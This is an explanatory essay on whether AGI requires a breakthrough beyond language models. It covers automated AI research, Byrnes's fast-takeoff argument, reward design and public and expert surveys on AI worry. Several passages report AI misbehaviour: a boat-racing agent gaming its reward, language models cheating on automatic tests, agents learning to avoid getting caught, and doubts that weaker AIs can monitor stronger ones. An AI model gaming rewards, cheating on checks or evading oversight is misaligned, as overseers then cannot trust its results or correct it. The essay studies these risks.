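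Rutherford was right that the methods he knew used far more energy than they released, but he was wrong to dismiss the whole goal for that reason. People who argue that LLMs can't become AGI, and that AGI is therefore far away, could be making the same mistake.

But Szilard did not know of any element that would work. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium could split, and the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942. So nuclear power needed two ideas, five years apart, and then four years of engineering that ended in a huge wartime project. The whole process took nine years, which is still very fast for something a leading expert had called moonshine.

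Fusion power, by contrast, has taken longer than predicted. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who was chairing a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that somebody would find a way to control fusion within two decades. More than 70 years later, no power station sells electricity from fusion. In December 2022 an American laboratory finally got more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers delivered, about 3 megajoules from 2, but the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid.

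Fusion is an awkward case for optimists because physicists already knew it was possible from the sun and from the hydrogen bomb, which had worked in 1952. Sutskever cites people as evidence that a better way of learning exists, but engineers can't tell from an example in nature how long it will take to build their own. AI does have one large advantage over fusion. Its experiments usually take between hours and months, while a big fusion experiment can take more than a decade to build.

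### Could AI find the idea?

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who runs Convergent Research, told Transformer that scaling might solve continual learning indirectly. A larger model "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher." In that case AGI would still require a breakthrough, but a larger model would make it.

Marblestone doubts that LLMs will come up with the new idea any time soon, because he thinks they will find it too hard to get outside their own paradigm. Others expect automated researchers within a year or two. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help.

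#### What the companies report

According to The Information, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in 2025 that the company expected to have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and AI capable of more advanced research by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

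Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reproduces an OpenAI chart in which every category of research activity has increased since the start of the year. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's figures measure how much work it gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, and that people still decide what needs doing. This matters for finding a new idea because searching for an unknown idea is not a well-defined task.

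Anthropic reported faster change in September 2026, saying that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the 26% figure warrants caution. Biased ratings are less likely to explain the increase, unless the newer ratings are more generous.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also describes progress on CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing results is useful preparation for doing original research, but it doesn't require a new idea.

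#### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on something closer to original research. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work, acting as conference reviewers.

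They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including fixing broken servers and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' early hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors.

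The agents failed because of what they did with those hypotheses. They began with their most ambitious one, tested it on a small dataset, dropped it when the test failed and moved on to something safer. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Each spent less than half of its model budget. AI reviewers repeatedly told them the work was not good enough, but they mostly responded by adding caveats.

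Dropping an idea after one small failure would be especially harmful in a search for a breakthrough, because good new ideas often work badly at first, as neural networks did for decades. A researcher with this habit will mostly find improvements that work immediately.

The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues found nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. Neither model is the newest, and the team plans to test stronger ones. For now, the result supports Marblestone's doubt. The agents could not do well on questions people had chosen for them, and finding a new paradigm also involves choosing the question.

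#### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

AI could also help indirectly, if better models speed up research, which produces better models, and so on. Cunningham and colleagues calculate when this loop would keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in staff or computing power. It does so if:

return to research × research gain from better AI × AI gain from better algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They put the AI gain from better algorithms at about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The remaining number is how much more productive each extra point on the index makes AI research, and it must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

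Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that a model from spring 2026 made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, short of the 15% needed, which would have required a gain of more than ninefold. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, since technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or about 2% to 4% per point.

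Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation very rough. They have almost no direct data on how much better AI helps research, and they think the effect is growing, so the loop could cross the threshold later. AI can speed up research even if the result is below the threshold, but the speedup would fade if companies stopped adding people and computing power. They are currently adding both, so METR's later finding that AI was probably behind most of Anthropic's recent speedup is compatible with a weak loop.

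Even a strong loop might not find the missing idea. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may be best at improvements that a computer can check with little compute, such as making existing software run faster, and worse at breakthroughs that let models learn efficiently in new situations. Suppose two parts of a training process each account for half of its cost, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by only 49.5%, and further work on that part saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues add that an AI working on narrow problems could still find a more general method by accident, perhaps even one that lets a model update its weights while people use it.

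In the arrival model, AI would help by shortening the average gap between ideas. If OpenAI has its automated researcher by March 2028, it might immediately double the rate of new ideas from one every four years to one every two. The chance of having two ideas by late 2031 would then rise from 36% to about 63%. This assumes that AI speeds up the whole search. If half of the four years goes into engineering and half into deciding what is worth trying, and AI doubles only the speed of the engineering, the average gap would shrink to three years. The chance would then be about 50%, even if the speedup began today.

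## Would AGI built on a new method be less reason to worry?

Someone who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough may conclude that there is little to worry about for now. That conclusion needs some further premises:

1. The breakthrough is a long way off.
2. After somebody makes it, there will be some warning before the new AI becomes dangerous.
3. People will use the time to prepare.

It also assumes that the new kind of AI would be no more dangerous than AGI built with current methods. Nobody knows how long a new idea would take, so a lot depends on the other assumptions. A long wait could make up for a short warning, but only if people prepared for the right kind of AI.

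### More time and slower change

The simplest reason to worry less is that needing a new method could give people more time to prepare. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, lists projects that pay off only after several years, such as starting a research field, finishing a PhD or rising through the ranks of a government. People have made some use of the past decade. When Ord met the researcher Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help.

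Extra years can also make things worse. Ord warns that if AI takes much longer than expected to transform the world, the public may stop listening to the people who raised concerns about it, leaving them with less influence when it matters.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason for calm. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity and expect its largest effects to take decades. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people use AI, not when a laboratory develops it. In a talk based on the essay and with the same title, Narayanan divides AI's development and adoption into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Early adopters try them, and eventually people and organisations change how they work.

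Each stage takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the disadvantages of not modernising are obvious. Delays like these give governments and employers a chance to notice and correct problems.

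Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if AI keeps improving rapidly, though people often take this for an argument that progress will stall. They say that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, which they apply to every kind of AI. Their argument is equally reassuring whether or not AGI needs a new idea, so it doesn't support the claim that people are safer because an idea is missing.

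They are also optimistic about control, which means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it has the wrong goals. They think this doesn't look particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough.

Slow adoption is a good defence against harms that grow with the number of users, but a much weaker one against a system that could cause a disaster while its developer was still testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. But they accept they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to build better versions of themselves. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to this. That looks less certain since METR's estimate that AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's recent speedup, although people still made the most important contributions.

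### Why Byrnes expects little warning

Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who doubts that language models can acquire continual learning by imitation, thinks AGI needs a new method. In 2025 he guessed that it would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years". Yet he is far more worried than most people who expect language models to lead to AGI. Early in 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophe for humanity at about 90%, with many caveats.

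He makes his case in two essays from 2025, the second of which is *Foom & Doom 2*. "Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities. Byrnes expects the new method to be "brain-like", meaning that it would use the same basic learning tricks as the human brain without copying any particular person's brain. His argument for a sudden rise has five steps:

1. **A better and fairly simple learning algorithm exists.** People can invent sciences and build companies without help from a more intelligent species. Byrnes credits this mainly to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. The design for the brain has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also describes the rest of the body.
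2. **It needs little computing power.** He thinks a single gaming chip might be enough to train a system with human-level abilities, using about a thousandth of the computing that went into the language models of 2022.
3. **It will look unimpressive for most of its development.** Language models already do so much that a rival method will attract little money or attention until it can do something they can't.
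4. **By then it will be almost finished.** Language models became useful early because they could imitate what people had written. A system that has to work things out for itself must solve most of the hard problems before it can do any useful intellectual work. Once it can reach human level, more training and a larger network should take it further.
5. **The last stretch will be short.** He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years on the calendar. By his account, the AI 2027 scenario implies millions of person-years.

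This doesn't require an AI that improves itself. Byrnes thinks self-improvement could also happen, but that it would only shorten an already short period.

If he is right, a sceptic could correctly say for 15 years that nothing has replaced language models and then have only months to react. Watching the largest data centres would not help much either, because he thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train the new system.

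The estimate of computing power is one of the weakest parts of the argument, since nobody knows how much computing the brain does. If Byrnes's figure is 1,000 times too low, training would take about as much computing as GPT-4 did. That would be too much for a hobbyist with a gaming chip, but a well-funded company could still afford it.

### Where would its motives come from?

Byrnes also expects a brain-like AI to be less friendly than a language model, because language models learn from people. Pretraining makes a model write as people do, so it picks up their habits, including politeness and honesty, along with their knowledge.

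People don't learn from each other this way. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes gives the example of someone who sees a man queuing for ice cream. She learns where to get ice cream, but joins the queue only if she wants some. Most people would also feel some sympathy for the man or some desire to fit in. Byrnes attributes these feelings to innate social drives, which an AI would lack unless its developers built them in. An AI without these drives could understand people very well and not care about them at all.

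He uses invented numbers to illustrate how much of language models' ability comes from human text. Before any training, a model's chance of producing a correct proof of a hard theorem might be 10^-50. After pretraining it might be 0.1%, and after reinforcement learning 30%. Pretraining on human text would then have multiplied the chance by 10^47, and reinforcement learning by only 300.

#### The boat that never finished the race

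A system that learns purely by reinforcement gets its motives from a reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing, so it drove in circles and hit them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

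OpenAI suggested that such an agent could learn from human demonstrations, because nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the race. Pretraining on human text does something similar on an enormous scale. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising language models instead of agents that learn only from rewards. He thinks the values in so much human writing average out to something fairly normal, which developers can adjust towards honesty and helpfulness. He says an AI based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous".

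The boat was harmless because it was only playing a game. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to carry out long plans in the real world, so a badly chosen reward could produce a very competent agent with a strange goal. Punishing the agent for bad behaviour might just teach it to avoid getting caught, since developers can punish only the behaviour they notice.

The boat race is good evidence that a badly chosen reward can produce behaviour nobody wanted. It doesn't show that a more capable agent would deceive people or try to take power. Byrnes relies mostly on theory for that claim. He also thinks the problem can be solved. In his view, human brains learn from rewards too, and most people end up caring about others, so at least one reward function must produce kindness. He is trying to work out what that function is.

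#### Are language models losing this advantage?

Byrnes thinks language models are already becoming less trustworthy, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reinforces whatever passes the test, including cheating. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than the other public models it had tested, which fits this account, although one model doesn't establish a trend.

He doubts that language models can become AGI. But if they did, he would expect developers to have used much more reinforcement learning and some form of continual learning, which would weaken the influence of human text. AGI built with current methods might then be nearly as dangerous as brain-like AGI, and the lucky escape that Marblestone describes may apply only to the models built so far.

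### Could the transition be smoother?

Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who tracked METR's time horizons, agrees that a new method could matter a great deal, but he expects weaker versions to come first. Companies would probably combine these with language models, which would make progress more gradual. He also expects the first useful versions to need enormous computing power. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody would use a huge data centre to train a system that automates much of AI research, which would be hard to miss.

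The game of Go offers evidence for both sides. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the world's 1,000th-best player after 15 hours to somewhat above the best player after 40, using less than three times as much computing. That looks like the sudden jump Byrnes expects. But Greenblatt points out that comparisons within one run can exaggerate the speed of progress, and that Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range. He estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing.

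How long such an increase would take depends on how much computing the system uses at the start. If a human-level system ran on one gaming chip, its developer would need at most 300 chips, which a small company could buy in a week. If the system already filled the world's largest data centre, and the largest training systems kept growing about 3.55 times a year, the same increase would take between 2.7 and 4.5 years. Better algorithms would shorten that. Much of the disagreement about warning is therefore about how much computing the first human-level system would need.

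#### Mixing in imitation

Greenblatt thinks nearly any method could include some imitation of people, which would make early versions useful sooner. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. He imagines a module in a woman's brain that made her repeat whatever she had heard a colleague say in the same situation. The module would probably hinder her understanding, because she would say things that made no sense to her instead of asking what they meant. Greenblatt replies that language models do more than repeat. For example, training them on random computer code makes them better at many other things.

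The history of AlphaGo partly supports both Greenblatt and Byrnes. A version that imitated human games came first, as Greenblatt would expect. AlphaGo Zero then did better without human games, as Byrnes would expect.

Another reader argued that evolution built the brain in small steps, each of which had to be useful, so engineers should also get useful results along the way. Somebody answered that engineers might copy the parts in a different order. The steam engine developed gradually from cruder machines, but someone copying a modern one part by part may find that nothing works until the last part is in place.

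Greenblatt's objections are a reason to expect some warning, but not necessarily much. He expects the rise to take between six months and a few years, with some chance of about a decade. That is slower than Byrnes forecasts, but many of the projects on Ord's list take longer.

#### It depends on the breakthrough

Byrnes's argument fits David Silver's plan to do without human data, but it applies much less well to a continual learning method for existing language models, because such a system would start with the habits its model had picked up from human text. Its developers would also already be running it in large data centres and selling it to millions of people.

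An addition to language models would probably arrive sooner than a replacement for them. So the breakthroughs that would give people the most time are also the most likely to produce an unfamiliar and dangerous kind of AI. If people who take comfort in thinking language models are the wrong design are right, there will be more time to prepare for an AI that lacks much of the protection human text provides.

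### Would today's safety work carry over?

If safety research on language models didn't apply to a new method, people could spend the time before it arrived preparing for the wrong thing. Greenblatt says in the discussion below *Foom & Doom 2* that training on human ratings, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) and control should all transfer straightforwardly.

Byrnes disagrees about training on human ratings. In a language model, the ratings mostly help to select the better behaviours from those that pretraining has already produced, and developers often add a penalty that keeps the model from changing too much. If they optimise too strongly for high ratings, the model produces strange outputs that happen to score well, such as one word repeated many times. A brain-like AI would have no pretrained behaviours to select from, so it would have to learn its behaviour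 from scratch through rewards, which requires the strong optimisation that makes ratings unreliable.

He is also sceptical about using weaker, trusted AIs to check stronger ones. Suppose an AI has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company. A checker couldn't judge one of its decisions without learning most of what it had learned. The AI would also keep changing as it learned, so a safety test it passed in January might mean little by June. These problems would arise with any system that learns continually, including one based on a language model.

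Interpretability and control probably have better prospects. A brain-like AI would still be some kind of learning system with internal workings to study, though researchers would have to adapt their tools. Control includes limiting what an AI can access, and those limits don't depend on how it got its goals. But both approaches protect people only if the developer uses them, and that would be hard to ensure if thousands of small groups could build the system.

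The field has already been through one change of this kind. When OpenAI described the boat race in 2016, the worry was about agents trained by reinforcement learning, and large language models didn't exist yet. The same problem came back when developers began rewarding language models for passing automatic tests and some models cheated. Two of the remedies OpenAI proposed in 2016, human demonstrations and human feedback, also became standard ways to train language models. So the understanding of the problem and some of the tools carried over, but models still cheat. A brain-like method might be a bigger change, though nobody can test that until one exists.

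### Preparing without a date

Ord thinks people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of choosing one. He forecasts "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now.

He compares the situation to that of a town beside a volcano that has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't ignore the danger just because the volcano probably won't erupt. Likewise, someone who is 80% sure that AGI needs a breakthrough several decades away still has to allow for a 20% chance of being wrong. Waiting for certainty doesn't work either, because the uncertainty may last until the AI arrives.

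The same reasoning supports projects that take years to have an effect. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. A book or research programme that needs five years therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI could not arrive first.

How confident people are that AGI is far off should still affect what they do. Ord suggests that anyone planning for later dates should rely less on measures designed around today's companies and governments, which may be very different by then. They can put more into training researchers and building organisations. Byrnes would add research on reward functions for brain-like AI. He wants it done before the method looks important, because there may be little time afterwards.

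Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the ability to cope with problems that nobody predicted. They point out that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast for 2026 was impressively accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. A government that can respond quickly to surprises would be useful whether AGI came from language models or from something else.

### Harms that don't need AGI

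Even if AGI were a century away, AI could still hurt people in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor mention AI companions and chatbots that agree too readily with their users, which have contributed to cases of what people call "AI psychosis". Most observers didn't predict this. The widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised by September 2025, according to their guide.

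Jotwell, where legal scholars review each other's work, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against existing harms such as misinformation, deepfakes, job losses and environmental damage. The belief that AGI needs a breakthrough doesn't extend to those laws either, because deepfakes, for example, harm people whether or not language models can become AGI.

Badly chosen rewards can also cause damage without AGI. Transformer says the boat's behaviour would be much less funny in a system that managed a hospital or a power grid. Such a system could do a lot of harm even if it were useless at everything else.

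These harms could grow even if AI stopped improving, because people would keep finding new uses for existing systems. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI's social effects in three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if one considers only the abilities AI had when they wrote.

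## Are people who think AGI is far off less worried?

Surveys often ask people when they expect AGI, but rarely whether they think it needs a new idea. The AAAI survey came close by asking about scaling, but its respondents were AI researchers and students, not the public. Most of the evidence therefore uses the expected date as a substitute. This is a poor substitute because people like Hassabis think an idea may be missing and still expect AGI soon.

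These surveys also show only associations. If people who expect AGI late tend to worry less, the late date may not be the reason.

### When does the public expect AGI?

In 2023, the Sentience Institute ran a nationally representative survey of Americans called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). The median respondent expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five.

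The survey gave no definitions, so it is hard to know what respondents had in mind. Researchers usually treat AGI as at least roughly human-level, yet respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI. Some may have thought AGI meant an improved version of ChatGPT.

A later survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, produced similar dates. In it, 49% of Americans expected "expert-level" AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. Very few thought either would never exist. In an undated Public First poll, 55% of Americans thought AI would reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, which is later but still well within most people's lifetimes.

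GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a January 2019 report, found that Americans already gave a 50% chance of such intelligence by 2026, much sooner than experts did. GPT-3 didn't exist yet, so the respondents can't have been judging whether today's methods would be enough. People who give early dates now may not be judging that either.

The public sometimes expects AI milestones later than experts do. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The public's median was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. People seem to give early dates for a vague term like "AGI" and later ones for a specific achievement.

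#### Sweden

Swedes are much more doubtful. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take a survey in 2024, and 1,026 completed it. 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as people, which the paper treats as AGI. About 13% expected this within ten years.

The wording probably lowered these numbers, since AI Impacts also got much later dates from researchers when it asked about occupations instead of tasks. A Swede who doubts that a robot will ever be a good priest may still expect AI to do nearly all office work.

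More Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected AI to do every job. So at least some people who don't expect AGI in that sense still think AI could escape control.

Fors Connolly and colleagues also sorted people into three groups, using their answers to five questions about AI's effects but not the one about jobs:

| Group | Share | Expect medical breakthroughs | Expect mass unemployment | Expect uncontrollable AI |
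|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 47% | 96% | 21% | 11% |
| Ambivalents | 42% | 81% | 70% | 65% |
| Sceptics | 11% | 33% | 8% | Few |

Doubts about AI's progress don't seem to explain why most calm people are calm, since the sceptics are the smallest group. The optimists, who expect AI to do a great deal and think most of it will be good, outnumber them four to one. Some optimists may also believe that dangerous AI would need a breakthrough, but the survey had no question about this.

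### Is the public calm?

The idea that people are relaxed because they are waiting for a breakthrough assumes that they are relaxed. Americans, at least, are not.

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June for *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Of these, 52% said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 9% said it made them more excited than concerned. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

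Worry about AI looks less intense when polls ask people to rate its risks or compare them with others, rather than just say whether they are concerned. In a poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, while 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three likeliest causes of human extinction from a list, 9% to 16% in each country included AI, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war.

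Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found an even bigger gap between belief and priority. Of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it as a top-two issue. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high.

This could be because the danger seems distant, since a disaster expected in 2080 may not outrank the cost of housing this year. It could also be because people feel helpless. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he worried about self-driving trucks and thought of the film *The Terminator*, but had no control over what happened. A person can also worry about AI and still think other issues matter more at the next election.

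#### Did worry rise as AGI seemed to get closer?

The Sentience Institute found that between 2021 and 2023, Americans became more concerned about AI and came to expect sentient AI sooner. ChatGPT came out during that period. Pew also found that the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023.

That fits the idea that people worry more when they think advanced AI is near. But ChatGPT also gave people more immediate things to worry about, including cheating in schools and losing their own jobs, so worry could have risen even if the expected dates had not changed.

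Pew's overall figure has hardly changed since 2023, even though AI has improved enormously. This doesn't show that when people expect AGI has no effect on how worried they are, because their expectations may not have changed much either. In 2023, the median American in the AIMS survey already expected AGI within two years, so the date had little room to get closer.

Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years, especially among young adults. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in September. Nothing suggests that Democrats expect AGI that much sooner than Republicans do, so politics probably also affects worry in ways unrelated to when people expect AGI.

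### Why some people reject the warning about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Many prominent AI researchers signed it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed and why.

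About 31% disagreed. Researchers read these 342 people's explanations and counted the reasons in each one:

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
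| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

"Not yet" is the closest of these to believing that AGI is far off. About one in five people who disagreed gave this answer, or 7% of everyone in the survey. Even they may not have been thinking about breakthroughs, since someone who writes that AI isn't a threat yet could expect ordinary progress to make it a threat in ten years.

Rethink Priorities noticed that many people argued from "AI can't do this now" to "we needn't worry now" without saying why there would be time to respond later. These people may have had good reasons that they didn't write down.

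The most common answer partly reflects the statement's wording. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so a person could disagree just because she considers nuclear war more urgent. Nearly 8% of those who disagreed gave both this reason and "not yet", perhaps because an immediate problem seems to deserve attention before a future one.

Rethink Priorities warns that respondents' stated reasons may be rationalisations. Someone might dismiss the warning because nobody she knows takes it seriously, then write "not yet" because the survey asked for a reason. Persuading her that AGI was close might not change her mind. The respondents also came from an online panel, and Rethink Priorities did not weight these figures to represent the country.

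### What Field found among experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts when they expected AGI and how worried they were about AI. He defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and estimates that about 10% replied. The final sample had 111 people, two-thirds of them academics.

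Field asked respondents how far they agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", on a scale from 1 to 5. Overall, 42% agreed. Academics averaged 3.18, people in industry 2.93, and AI safety researchers 1.86. The safety researchers' averages are all consistent with a group of only seven people, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship on AI safety, so their answers are weak evidence about safety researchers in general.

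Field then measured how strongly agreement with this statement correlated with other answers. A correlation of 1 means two answers rise together perfectly, −1 means one falls exactly as the other rises, and 0 means they have no such relationship.

| Other answer | Correlation with "too far away to be worth worrying about" |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 0.33 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 0.30 |
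| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 0.23 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 0.22 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | −0.24 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | −0.29 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | −0.31 |

The last row shows that experts who doubted that existing paradigms could produce AGI were somewhat more likely to call AGI too far away to worry about. This is the closest these surveys come to testing whether people who think AGI needs a breakthrough worry less.

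The correlation of −0.31 is modest, with one answer accounting for about 10% of the variation in the other (0.31² ≈ 0.10). Judging from Field's significance figures, about 83 people answered both questions. With so few respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.5.

Another problem is that the statement combines a claim about distance with a claim about worry. An expert who expects AGI in 2080 and thinks people should start preparing now would disagree with it. So would an expert who expects AGI next year and considers it harmless. Those who agree hold both views, so some correlation with "risks are overstated" is almost guaranteed. The correlation with views on existing paradigms is harder to explain this way, but it could come entirely from the claim about distance. Experts who think an idea is missing may expect AGI later without being any less worried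 about it.

Many of the experts surveyed doubt that current methods can produce AGI but still take the risks seriously. Only 27% agreed that existing paradigms can produce AGI, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Even if everyone in the 27% was also in the 77%, half of the experts must have agreed with the second statement but not the first.

#### Did the unworried know less about AI safety?

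Field attributes some of the scepticism to unfamiliarity with AI safety. He asked experts how well they knew several of its ideas, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of those experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23) or to think we can always turn AI off (−0.30).

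But familiarity with safety concepts had no clear relationship with saying that AGI was too far away. The correlation was −0.14 for instrumental convergence and −0.09 for the alignment problem, both small enough to be chance in a sample of this size. Of the topics compared, only Markov random fields, a specialised statistical tool in machine learning, had a clear relationship. Experts who knew more about it were more likely to say that AGI was too far away (0.28). So experts who dismissed AGI as distant were not clearly less informed about safety, and they may have known slightly more about some technical parts of the field.

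Field also gave each participant a short article to read. Three of the four articles warned about the dangers of advanced technology, but none of the four changed opinions much. But five minutes of reading is a weak test, and people who had spent years on the subject could still have changed their minds because of what they learned.

### Forecasters who disagreed about the danger

In a 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people, some very concerned about AI and some sceptical, spend weeks discussing why they disagreed. Afterwards, the concerned group still gave a 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%.

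Different expectations about when AGI will arrive don't explain why the sceptics were less worried. Like the other group, most sceptics thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically important cognitive work by the end of the century.

The timing of the harm itself mattered more. The Institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population and very low wellbeing. The sceptics put the chance of such an outcome at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The two questions cover different harms, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that many sceptics expected serious trouble to develop slowly after AGI, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's other effects to.

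The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. One of the best they found would have closed only about 5% of the gap, so they probably didn't disagree mainly about the next few years of progress. The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so their answers can't show how common each view is.

### What could explain a link between distance and worry?

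If a large survey found a clear correlation between expecting AGI later and worrying less about AI, there would be three possible explanations.

**The obvious explanation is that distance reduces worry.** People tend to give less attention to a problem they expect in 50 years than to one they expect next year, and some assume that somebody else will have solved it by then. If this is right, someone who became convinced that AGI was five years away would worry more.

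**Lack of worry can make AGI seem distant.** A researcher who enjoys her work and finds talk of extinction embarrassing has a reason to like arguments that AGI is decades away. If she already thinks the danger is exaggerated, she may also assume that claims about rapid progress come from the same excitable people. Her lack of worry would then have led her to expect AGI late, so a new forecast might not make her more worried. Similarly, a frightened person may find early dates more believable.

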